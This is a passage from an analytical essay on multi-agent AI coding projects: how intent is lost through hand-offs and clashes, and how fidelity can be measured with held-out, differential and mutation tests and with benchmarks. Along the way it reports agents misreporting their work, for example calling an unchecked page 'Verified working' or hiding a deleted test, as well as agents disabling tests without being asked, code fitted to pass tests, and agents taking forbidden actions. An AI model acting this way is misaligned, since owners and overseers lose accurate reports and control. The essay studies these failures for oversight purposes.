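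The rule about ambiguity may also have made agents less likely to ask a person for a decision. They asked in five steps without any file, nine with the neutral file and one with the rulebook. These numbers are too small to settle anything, but the effect would make sense, because an agent has less reason to mention a doubt if the rulebook already determines how to resolve it. Bun's rulebook had the opposite instruction, to flag ambiguity and not to guess.

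### Requiring a deviation log

A team could require each agent to submit a deviation log listing every point where its work departs from the spec, with the reason and the place in the code. The harness would have to reject work submitted without a log, or agents might leave it out, as they apparently did with the confidence notes in the Bun port.

The closest thing in use may be a technique that Niko Matsakis, one of the designers of Rust, describes in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (baby steps, 2026). It is for judgments that no program can check, such as whether a set of tests is enough to establish a requirement. The agent makes the judgment and saves an evidence file with its reasons and the inputs it relied on. An automatic check confirms that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate. If an input later changes, the check fails and the agent must reconsider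 its judgment. Other agents can also reread the reasons and may find something the first one missed.

Matsakis presents this as a technique he has been tinkering with, and he doesn't claim that a machine can check the reasons. An agent that reports a deleted test as converted could also write "no deviations" in the deviation log, and the harness would accept it.

A log is harder to falsify if it has one row for every requirement and each row names the code and the test that satisfy it. The harness can then confirm that the test exists and has run. In the case of the deleted test, a list with a row for each old test would have been missing a row or named a test that no longer existed. Such a list might also help with honest oversights, because the agent has to look for a counterpart to each old check, much as it did in the rewrite where agents restored the check 11 times out of 11.

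Each row also needs a third answer besides "done" and "not done". *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) recommends treating "I couldn't check" as a separate answer. This would have helped in one of Transluce's sessions, where an agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar under "Verified working", though the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it.

None of this covers unwritten requirements or things the agent added without being asked. Additions are easier to find by reading the change itself. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a separate AI judge that compares each proposed change with the original request. The company added it because some agents went beyond their instructions, for example by reorganising code or disabling unreliable tests. Because it sees the request as well as the change, the judge can detect unrequested additions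 without relying on the agent's honesty. It is probably weaker on omissions, because a missing check leaves nothing in the new code to flag.

Somebody also has to read the logs, because a keyword search misses too much. Dhuri used one to find messages in which agents had asked for confirmation before a destructive action. The search found seven, and reading the messages brought the total to 28. A team that relied on such a search would miss most of what its agents had told it and wrongly conclude that they had kept quiet.

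### An experiment on disclosure

Sumner's rulebook relied on agents to flag their doubts. Ma and colleagues would expect them to neglect a log that nobody scores. An experiment could test this by giving agents tasks with one requirement they cannot meet, so that every agent has to depart from the spec. One group would work as usual, and a second would have to submit a log, which the harness would check only for existence. A third would have to fill in a log row for each requirement, and the harness would check the tests named there. Researchers would then classify each departure as flagged, buried, silent or denied, and read the agent's reasoning to see whether it had noticed the problem.

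Planting the departures reduces the number of sessions the experiment needs. If researchers waited for severe overselling to occur naturally, they would need about 2,300 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its rate from 2% to 1%. If agents did not report 40% of the planted departures and a log reduced that to 20%, about 80 sessions in each group would be enough.

If the second group disclosed nearly as much as the third, an instruction to keep a log would be enough, and Sumner's trust in flagging would look justified. A large gap between the two groups would support Ma and colleagues. If many agents in the third group still filled in every row without noticing a requirement they had missed, the owner would need to compare the finished program with the spec separately, because no change to the reporting rules would reveal those departures.

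## Whether more agents means more intent lost

A single agent can misread a spec, write code that passes the tests but doesn't do what was asked, or leave an awkward fact out of its report. When these faults appear in a project with 64 agents, the number of agents may not be the cause. A fair test compares the project with one agent that runs the same model, has the same instructions and gets as much time as it needs.

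A group of agents can lose intent in ways that a lone agent would mostly avoid. In *hand-off loss*, a requirement drops out or changes when one agent passes work to another. In a *clash*, agents make incompatible choices because they can't see what the others have chosen. In a *shared-cause error*, a mistake in something all the agents rely on, such as a rulebook, appears in all of their work.

### What a message leaves out

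Suppose each hand-off keeps 98% of the requirements. After ten in a row, the share that remains is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18 of every 100 requirements never reach the last agent. This model fits a chain in which each agent knows only what the one before it wrote. It doesn't fit a lead agent that instructs 999 helpers directly. Each helper is then one hand-off from the lead and gets 98% of the requirements for its own task, however many other helpers there are.

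Requirements that apply everywhere are more likely to get lost. The Bun port's rule about treating text as bytes mattered in many files. If a lead had to repeat such a rule in 64 messages and remembered it 98% of the time, the chance that all 64 agents received it would be 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%. Sumner avoided this by having every agent read the same rulebook.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) bases a similar argument on a theorem from information theory. If an agent's work Y depends on the original instructions X only through a message M, then

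I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The work can't reflect the instructions better than the message does. A file with the original instructions gets round this limit, because the work then no longer depends on the message alone.

Longer messages lose less intent but use more tokens. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) puts the total for a chain with L hand-offs at roughly (L + 1)x + 2mL tokens, where x is the number each agent uses on its own work and m is the length of a message, counted twice because one agent writes it and another reads it. With ten hand-offs and 10,000 tokens of work per agent, the total is 120,000 tokens if each message is 500 tokens long and 210,000 if each is 5,000.

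*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured hand-off loss. Models had to interview a simulated customer and then build an AI agent for a business task, such as reviewing contracts. A lead agent, the orchestrator, passed the coding to a second agent that saw only what the orchestrator wrote to it. The orchestrator had the name of the field in which documents would arrive, `file_data`, but in one build it told the coding agent that "The document text is whatever is in the input". The coding agent guessed other field names, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

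The field name was lost in 29 of the 126 builds that had to read attachments, or 23%. On the contract task, builds with this fault scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. Claude Opus 5 never lost the name, while the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 lost it in 7 of 18 builds. Three of the models also did the same tasks in harnesses where the agent that wrote the code could read the specification itself, and all 54 of the resulting programs could read attachments.

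Other failures in *AppSci-Bench* had nothing to do with delegation. In 25 builds, the program returned answers in the wrong format, and in 19 of those the orchestrator had never found out from the customer what format to use. Two builds without an orchestrator failed for the same reason.

A requirement can also survive a hand-off in a weaker form. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer who finds that nobody has approved sending a summary outside the company. The message to the next agent mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and that agent asks to send the summary. After several rounds of compression, 97% of such conditions had lost their force or disappeared, and the next agent chose a forbidden action 32% of the time.

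These percentages aren't rates for ordinary projects, because the tasks were artificial and the receiving agents had to treat the message as authoritative. The repair should apply to ordinary projects better than the percentages do. Sun and colleagues added a full statement of the condition to the damaged messages: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what to do meanwhile. Forbidden actions fell from 85% to none. Telling the agents to check for authorisation worked almost as well, but it left the messages damaged, so a later agent without that instruction could still take a forbidden action.

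Letting agents talk freely doesn't guarantee that a fact gets through either. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, and the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

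### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write, from scratch, a C compiler that could compile Linux. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

No agent was in charge. Each agent had its own copy of the code and a loop that started a new session as soon as the last one ended. To claim a task, an agent added a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second agent choose a different one. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its text file.

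This worked well while there were many separate failing tests to choose from. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so running 16 agents helped no more than running one.

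Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a known-good reference. The harness compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the selected files. If it didn't, the harness could switch some of them back to GCC and retry to narrow down the fault. This let the agents find and fix different bugs at the same time. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and finding those took a further search.

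The final compiler could build Linux for three families of processors and compile the game Doom. Carlini had wanted it to have no dependencies, but on ordinary PC processors it still needed GCC to compile the code for one early stage of starting Linux, because its own output for that stage took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that runs, were unfinished and buggy. Even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC with none.

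Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the design and was generally impressed. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) quotes him comparing it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he also wrote that "Several design choices suggest optimization toward passing tests" rather than toward the general abstractions a human would build.

A single agent might well have produced the same design. SkyWalking's maintainer had the same complaint about Claude while watching it work and stopping it by hand. Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's faults, but new features kept breaking old ones, so he thinks it had nearly reached the model's limits. Of the problems he describes, the one most clearly caused by working in parallel was that the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, which delayed the work but didn't lose any intent.

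The duplicated code is harder to attribute to the number of agents. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate functions, which other agents had written without noticing the existing ones. But every session started with no memory of earlier sessions and had to learn the state of the project from notes and code. A single agent working through 2,000 sessions in a row would have had to hand off work to itself just as many times.

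### Choices that don't fit together

Suppose a rulebook doesn't say what a function should return when it finds nothing. A model chooses an empty list 90% of the time and an error message 10% of the time. One agent that decides once and keeps to its decision gives the program a single convention. If 16 agents decide separately, the chance that they all agree is

0.9¹⁶ + 0.1¹⁶ ≈ 0.19

so the program has an 81% chance of containing both conventions. If the model chose the empty list 99% of the time, the risk would still be 15%. This model applies when the same question comes up in every agent's work and nobody can see how the others answered it.

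Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, ran into such clashes with far larger groups. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how planner agents divided up the job of building a version of the database SQLite from its 835-page manual, and worker agents carried out the pieces. In the older system, planners that had no information about each other built the same thing in different ways. One two-hour run produced 54 code packages, including three separate ones for SQL, the language for querying databases. It also had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where agents had made incompatible changes to the same file.

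Cursor then changed how the agents coordinated. Planners had to make the design decisions themselves and make sure that the same question wasn't decided separately in two parts of the job. They recorded decisions in shared documents, and code that relied on a decision had to contain a reference to it that the compiler checked. A neutral agent resolved merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or give up their own. With the same model, the new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and settled on nine packages.

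After four hours, the new system's databases passed 73% to 85% of a test suite that the agents didn't know about, while the old system's passed 11% to 77%. With Fable 5 as the planner, both systems' databases eventually passed every test, but the old system's had 64,305 lines of code and the new system's had 9,908. An owner who wanted a maintainable database would much prefer the shorter one, a difference that the test results don't show.

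Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that were merged fell steeply as the groups grew, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work.

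Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference. The games were bad under every arrangement, with confusing controls and a pace too fast or too slow for people. So the merge rate, which improved so much with newer models, is a poor measure of whether anyone would want the games.

Clashes matter less when the pieces are independent. Anthropic also had 45 agents look for security holes in 15 open-source projects, sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. An agent that missed a hole didn't spoil another agent's work. Together they found 266 holes, while agents that worked separately on assigned sections found 21, using about a quarter as many tokens. Only 12 findings were common to both methods. In the sections that both covered, they used a similar number of tokens per finding.

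### One wrong rule in 1,448 files

A shared rulebook prevents many clashes, but a mistake in it can affect every file. In this table, based on the Bun port's 1,448 files, each file has a 1% chance of an isolated mistake, and a rule that applies to every file has a 1% chance of being wrong.

| | Scattered slips | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong files | 14 | 14 |
| Usual result | 7 to 22 wrong files | none in 99 projects, all 1,448 in the hundredth |
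| Chance of seeing an error in 20 random files, if there are any | about 18% | 100% |
| Repair | find and fix each one | correct the rule and redo the files |

The wrong rule does far more harm when it happens, but a person who knows what the files should do can find it by reading a few of them, while AI reviewers that use the same rulebook probably won't. In a real port, a bad rule may harm only some of the files it covers, as Bun's rule about exclusive access did, so a person who reads only a few files can miss it.

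A single agent would also follow a wrong rule, but it would produce less code before anyone noticed. At the Bun port's peak of 1,300 lines a minute, a mistake unnoticed for an hour could affect 78,000 lines. One agent working at a 64th of that speed would have written about 1,200 lines.

Agents can share a cause of error even without a rulebook, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of changes) named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents could build anything impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

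This likeness makes agents more likely to agree on what a function should return, which prevents clashes. It also makes them more likely to pick the same name or the same task, and to misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Mixing models from different companies would make a shared misreading less likely, but the agents would probably disagree more about anything the rulebook leaves open.

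### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026, nearly failed for lack of coordination. Dozens of agents had some early success, but Anthropic says they "quickly lost track of the project's state". They also duplicated work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026) by DAPLab, the Columbia University group whose platform Anthropic then adopted.

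The platform, Prove2Me, kept a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. An agent could ask which statements were unproved and ready to work on. Each statement and its proof had separate files, so agents rarely had to edit the same file, and plain-language descriptions helped them find results to reuse.

Agents also corrected what others had put on the platform. One had estimated that a lemma would take days, but Anthropic's record of the run shows another agent checking the proof idea and finding that it relied on a theorem the project expected to take months. People mostly just set priorities, for example by asking for one of the main intermediate theorems "to be done soon".

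*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Lance Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run that used 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, without Prove2Me. They received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and shared a database where they could claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Nobody told them how to divide the job. The harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, along with encouragement to keep going.

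They finished in 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for the first run. They used about a third as many tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long.

But the 1,000 agents started with much more than the September agents, who had a one-line goal and wrote the intermediate statements themselves. The later run began with 59 of these milestones already chosen, the definitions they used, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the September run had proved. The milestones showed where to divide the proof, which is the decision that Cursor's planners got wrong when they duplicated one another's work. The later run also used a newer model. Nobody can tell from two runs how much of the improvement came from the model, the number of agents or the material they were given.

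The milestones probably mattered a great deal for coordination. Each was an exact statement that every agent could read in full, and a program checked its proof. A helper that received a garbled message from the lead could go back to the original statement. Giving a second team of 1,000 only the final theorem would show how well the agents can set milestones themselves. Giving a team of 50 all 60 statements would show what the other 950 agents contributed.

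In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had about 30,000 agents translate a 500-page mathematics textbook into Lean within a week. These agents had to produce more of the statements themselves. A model chose 340 theorems and definitions as targets. One reviewer agent compared the Lean statements with the book, and another checked the quality of the code. All 340 ended up in Lean with complete proofs. But the agents also wrote a lot of material that nobody needed, even though some of them were assigned to watch for side work. The clean-up began only after Gloeckle and colleagues changed the prompts.

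### The same budget for one agent

A group of agents usually costs more to run than a single agent, so a better result may just reflect the extra spending. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget equal. The best team did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. The worst did 70% worse on a planning game in which each step depended on earlier ones. By the paper's measure, mistakes multiplied 17-fold when agents worked independently and about fourfold when a central agent checked the results.

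Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to help when a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks and to hurt when it solves more. Yang and Shi (2026) tested this rule on customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*. One agent or a team of three had to help a simulated customer while following a company's written policy, with the same limit on the tokens they could write. The team scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two settings where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team without the limit at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times the cost.

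Part of the reason was a bad hand-off. The planning agent had never seen the descriptions of the tools that another agent used on its behalf. That second agent deviated from about three quarters of the orders to change the company's records, though some of the deviations may have been harmless or even corrections. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't run it in the full experiment, so their result may reflect this team's design more than teams in general. They also used small models.

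*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy when a model passed search questions to other agents. When the answers were too recent for the model to know, delegation could make it much less accurate, while the same model did much better using the search tools itself. Distorted questions were one recurring cause.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), a study of web applications, varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 and found that token use per agent was lowest at around eight. Total token use kept rising, and this comparison didn't measure how well the applications worked, so it is not a reason to stop at eight agents.

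For someone in a hurry, it is fair to compare one agent with many over an equal time as well as on an equal budget. One agent working at the speed of each of the Bun port's 64 agents would have taken almost two years to do what they did in 11 days. Bun would have changed a great deal by then, and a faithful port of the old version would no longer have been what its owner wanted.

The evidence so far suggests that the number of agents matters less than how they get their instructions. Cursor's results improved greatly after it changed how its agents were coordinated, and the attachment failures in *AppSci-Bench* disappeared where the agent writing the code could read the specification. But neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of agents, because Cursor changed several things at once and the *AppSci-Bench* harnesses without an orchestrator often used more tokens.

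### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could give one model the same spec and the same total budget under four conditions:

1. One agent keeps its full record of the work from start to finish.
2. One agent at a time works in short sessions and leaves notes for the next.
3. Sixteen agents work at once and know only what a lead agent tells them.
4. Sixteen agents work at once and can all read the original spec and a shared list of decisions.

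Some requirements in the spec would affect one part of the program, some would affect every part, and some would require two parts to fit together. Hidden tests would check all of them, and the person who wrote the spec would try the finished programs. In half the projects, the researchers would also plant a wrong rule and count how many files it reached before an agent reported it.

If the short sessions lost as much intent as the 16 agents with a lead, hand-offs would be the main problem, and using fewer agents wouldn't solve it. If the agents' work clashed, parts would fail to fit together in the third condition but not in the first two. If the fourth condition did as well as the first, owners could use as many agents as they liked, provided every agent could read the original.

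The researchers would have to compare whole projects instead of counting each requirement as a separate result, because one lost message can spoil many requirements. If scores under the same condition typically varied by about ten percentage points, 17 projects per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two conditions. Cursor's cheapest SQLite build cost $1,339. At that price, all 68 projects would cost about $91,000, a little over half the cost of the Bun port.

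## How to measure fidelity to intent beyond passing tests

Researchers comparing one agent with sixteen need to score the finished programs, and an owner with a single program has to decide whether to ship it. The share of tests passed doesn't help with either if the agents kept working until it reached 100%. A better measure needs evidence from outside those tests, such as tests the agents never ran, an older program to compare against, or a person's judgment.

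### Tests the agents never ran

A held-out test is one that the agents neither see nor run while they work. A team that already has a test suite can get held-out tests without writing new ones by setting some aside at random before the work starts and running them once at the end. Code that implements the behavior the tests are meant to check should pass the held-out tests about as often as the others, while code fitted to the particular tests the agents had will pass the held-out ones less often.

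Sumner's team could have withheld a tenth of Bun's 4,174 test files, about 417, from the agents. If 12 of those had failed at the end, the team could have estimated that about 3% of *untested* requirements go wrong. The team could then have given the agents the 417 files and had them repair the faults, but after that the files would be ordinary tests and couldn't provide a second estimate.

The estimate covers only the kinds of requirement that somebody thought to test. It also fails if the held-out tests exercise the program in the same way as the others. In the Angular experiment, the demo pages did sort and resize, so 50 more browser tests of the same kind would have passed too. A useful held-out test would have installed the library in a fresh application. Agents with internet access may also look up the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a coding benchmark that scores a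 run zero if it is flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution.

Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench's held-out tests. METR also had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few issues, the true rate of such errors could be almost one in five. Even so, failing a held-out test is much better evidence that a patch has a problem than passing is that it has none.

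### Comparison with an older program

SkyWalking's maintainer and Krieger both compared a new program with the old one on the same inputs. Such a differential test can miss differences that appear only on inputs nobody thought to try. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues at American Express (2026) tried to find those inputs automatically for programs written in COBOL. Many companies' accounting still runs on mainframe programs in this old language, often with little test data.

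Their method, the Locksmith Loop, works like this:

1. A conventional program translates the COBOL into Java. Both versions run on ordinary computers, with stand-ins that supply invented replies in place of the real files and databases.
2. Six search algorithms look for inputs and replies that make the COBOL program take a branch it hasn't taken before. One of them covers every pair of values for any two fields, because many COBOL branches depend on two fields at once.
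3. When two rounds in a row open no new branch, an AI agent proposes a way to force one open, for example by overriding the status code that comes back from reading a file. The harness makes the same change to both programs.
4. The harness compares the two versions on three points: which paragraphs (COBOL's named blocks of code) they entered, which outside operations they performed and in what order, and what values they ended with.
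5. If the two differ, the agent repairs the translator and leaves the Java alone, much as Anthropic advises for a recurring fault.

The largest program had 4,114 lines. The search algorithms reached 110 of its 142 paragraphs, and forcing branches open reached another 25. In total, the tests ran 397 of 432 branches, and the Java matched the COBOL in all 166 test cases.

The 166 out of 166 result is less impressive than it looks, because the agent repaired the translator or the stand-ins whenever a case failed. An owner would learn more from how often new inputs still exposed a difference towards the end. Nobody knows whether the versions agree on the 35 branches that never ran. On one of the two public programs, the tests entered 24 of 25 paragraphs but missed 38 of 146 branches, so whether coverage was "nearly complete", as the abstract says, depends on whether one counts paragraphs or branches.

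The three-point comparison could also miss some differences. Ferenczi and colleagues mention rounding, values that are wrong only in the middle of a run, and kinds of error that exist only in Java. Rounding matters in a billing program, though the comparison would catch a wrong total if it were among the final values. The researchers don't consider their tests sufficient on their own to approve a migration. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (2026) applies the approach to a program of 33,429 lines, about eight times as long.

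Unlike a test written from a spec, a differential test of a port covers requirements that nobody wrote down, provided the old program met them. For the same reason, it also preserves the old program's bugs. Ferenczi and colleagues accept this and say that they measure compatibility, not correctness.

### Breaking the program on purpose

The Locksmith Loop's forced changes are called mutations, but mutation testing is an older technique with a different aim, which is to measure how good a program's tests are. A tool makes many copies of a working program, puts one small fault in each and runs the tests on them. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and it is said to be killed if at least one test fails.

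mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input, so no test can kill it. No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant, so someone has to review the surviving mutants or accept a score that is a little too low. Anthropic's advice to check that a deliberately broken copy fails is mutation testing with a single mutant.

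The shop manager's rule is to drop every customer number that occurs more than once and keep the rest in their original order. The tests use only ascending lists in which no number occurs more than twice, such as 1, 2, 2, 3, 4.

| Change to the program | Output for 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy of each number | 1, 2, 3, 4 | killed |
| Drop only numbers that occur three times or more | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | killed |
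| Keep only the repeated numbers | 2, 2 | killed |
| Sort the result | 1, 3, 4 | survives |
| Drop only numbers that occur exactly twice | 1, 3, 4 | survives |
| Count the repeats from the end of the list | 1, 3, 4 | equivalent |

The score is 3 ÷ (6 − 1), or 60%. The survivors are more useful than the score because they show which two tests are missing, one with an unsorted list and one with a list in which three people share a number.

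The placeholder 64 in the Bun port was in effect a surviving mutant, since changing a number is a standard mutation. If the team had made the same change to the Zig program before the port, the tests would very probably have passed, and the team would have learned that no test checked the limit. A large program has too many possible mutants to try them all, but a random sample of 400 would estimate the mutation score to within about five percentage points.

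A perfect mutation score doesn't mean the program does what its owner wants. If the spec and the tests both wrongly required keeping one copy of each number, the tests could kill every mutant even though the program did the wrong thing. The small errors introduced in mutation testing are also a poor imitation of agents' mistakes, such as leaving out a feature or building it in the wrong place. Disabling whole functions comes closer, as in the ablation that exposed the unused Angular code.

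FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tests its graders on more ambitious wrong answers. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how each task's writer plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. The writer then produces a *correct* solution that differs from the reference, to check whether the grader is too strict. Ordinary mutation testing omits this second step, even though *SpecGuardBench* found that agents' checks often reject correct programs. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, a rival benchmark, but this is Cognition's analysis of its own product.

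They also run the agent's tests on the original, unfixed code. Those tests must fail there, because a test that passes on the broken program can't detect the bug. Any team could do the same for every bug fix with almost no extra work.

### Scoring each requirement separately

A test suite's pass rate unintentionally gives more weight to requirements with more tests. If 200 tests cover sorting and one covers refunds, a program that sorts correctly but can't issue refunds still passes 99.5% of them. Scoring each requirement once avoids this.

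Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), most of them at the game company KRAFTON, did this for computer games in *A2Z GameSpec-Bench*. Each of their 100 tasks gives an agent a design document, about 20,000 tokens long on average, and asks for a complete game. Before looking at any game, they turn the document into a fixed checklist that the agent doesn't see while it builds the first version. The average checklist has 69 rules about what must happen in a given situation and 32 invariants, which must always hold. Each checklist also records which rules depend on others. In one game, the player has to place sensors before pressing "Run".

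They collect evidence on the checklist in three ways. An AI evaluator reads the source code. Another watches recordings of the game as it responds to a fixed series of key presses. Finally, a bot plays the game and chooses its moves according to what happens. If the bot never reaches a rule in normal play, the evaluators set up the right situation and let it try from there. The final measure is a plain average:

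fidelity = (source score + replay score + play score) ÷ 3

The source score is the share of rules implemented multiplied by the share of invariants kept. If a game implements 90% of the rules and keeps 30 of 32 invariants, it scores 0.90 × 0.94, or about 0.84. Rules that many other rules depend on count for up to twice as much.

| Model | Fidelity, shorter documents | Fidelity, longer documents | All | Longer-document games that compiled and ran |
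|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 77.0 | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.9 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.5 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.1 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 98.7% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 51.4 | 27.5 | 39.5 | 86.0% |

Average fidelity across the nine models tested fell from 71.1 on the shorter documents to 51.1 on the longer ones, but about 94% of the games compiled and ran in both cases. Checking only that the games ran would not have revealed the decline.

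The three kinds of evidence often disagree. Only 76.8% of the rules that got full marks based on the source code were confirmed when the bot played, while 25.7% of those that got zero worked. An AI reviewer that compares the code with the spec can therefore be wrong in both directions. Watching the screen can also miss errors. In a game called *Abyssal Chain*, running out of oxygen must set the ship's hull to 0, but one version showed the right screen for a drowned crew and left the hull at 100.

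Counting requirements one by one can also overstate how well a program works when its parts don't work together. In games made by GPT-5.6 Sol, 72.4% of the rules linked to others passed when the evaluator judged each on its own, but only 22.7% passed when every rule they depended on also had to pass. The second figure is a rough guide because it comes from the links in the checklist rather than from playing the games, but the gap is large.

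Lee and colleagues also gave the verdicts back to an agent as feedback. After two rounds of revision, its games averaged 74.3, compared with 67.0 when the feedback came from an evaluator that had only the document and the code. The gain may be partly real improvement and partly fitting the checklist, because the same checklist was used for both the feedback and the final score. Keeping a random third of the requirements out of the feedback would separate the two.

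The overall score averages three different scales, and the play score counts a rule as unmet if the bot couldn't establish whether it worked, so 77 doesn't mean that 77% of the design survived. A low play score can reflect poor play by the bot rather than missing rules. In one comparison with a fixed budget, normal play was enough to test only 40.5% of the rules, and adding a round of situations set up in advance raised this to 48.5%.

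A bigger limitation for studying intent is that the benchmark doesn't measure how much of what a person wanted reached the design documents. AI agents wrote those documents by expanding short briefs, and models also did the judging, so none of the games was made for an actual designer. The benchmark measures only how much of a document reaches the product.

### Whether a maintainer would merge it

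Open-source maintainers express many of their requirements only when they reject a change, and FrontierCode tries to capture these. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing a short request and a detailed list of what they would require of the solution. The agent gets the request, the code and the project's general guidelines, and has to infer the rest of the requirements.

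Tests cover the program's behaviour, and commands check that it builds and follows the style rules. Other checks reject changes to files that have nothing to do with the task. An AI judge assesses matters such as readability. The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning that they would refuse the change if it failed one. The score for an attempt is then

score = 0 if any blocker fails, otherwise the weighted share of criteria met

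One task asked for a new function to print all the project's warnings. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and sent the others straight to the error stream. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function, so no test of the output could have caught the problem. The maintainer had made it a blocker, because if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

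Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger tasks and adds criteria for thoroughness. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of the code when a sibling part has the same bug. A good engineer fixes both without being told. Bun's agents missed this kind of bug when they patched three sibling functions and left the fourth unpatched.

In the results Cognition published on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. The top two models had scored 54.6% and 53.3% on version 1.1, which is easier. Cognition ran these tests before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

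The share of changes a maintainer would merge is probably higher than the 45.5% score. No attempt can score more than 100%, so at least 45.5% of them must have cleared every blocker. If half the attempts failed a blocker and scored zero, for example, and the rest met 91% of the criteria, the score would be 45.5%.

FrontierCode also applies the maintainers' criteria automatically, so nobody reads each patch to catch problems the criteria missed. METR's maintainers did read each patch. On average, the share they accepted was 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, after correcting for how often they rejected human work. Even when METR counted every patch that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the scores were about half as high as the automatic ones. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code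 or didn't fix the problem. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed tests, and METR had told them to overlook missing tests, so they may have been more lenient than usual.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, ran a similar test outside open source, giving six models, including the newest, real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

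Human acceptance comes closer to intent than any automatic check, but it doesn't scale to very large changes. The human-written versions of the patches in METR's study changed about 17 lines on average, while the Bun merge added a million lines. A maintainer also represents the project, whose goals may differ from those of the person who asked for the change.

### Putting a number on one finished program

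Fidelity, defined as the chance that a passing program is acceptable, measures a process that could produce many programs. The shop manager has only one billing program and wants to know *how much* of what they asked for is in it. They can estimate this by sampling, the way a pollster estimates support for a party.

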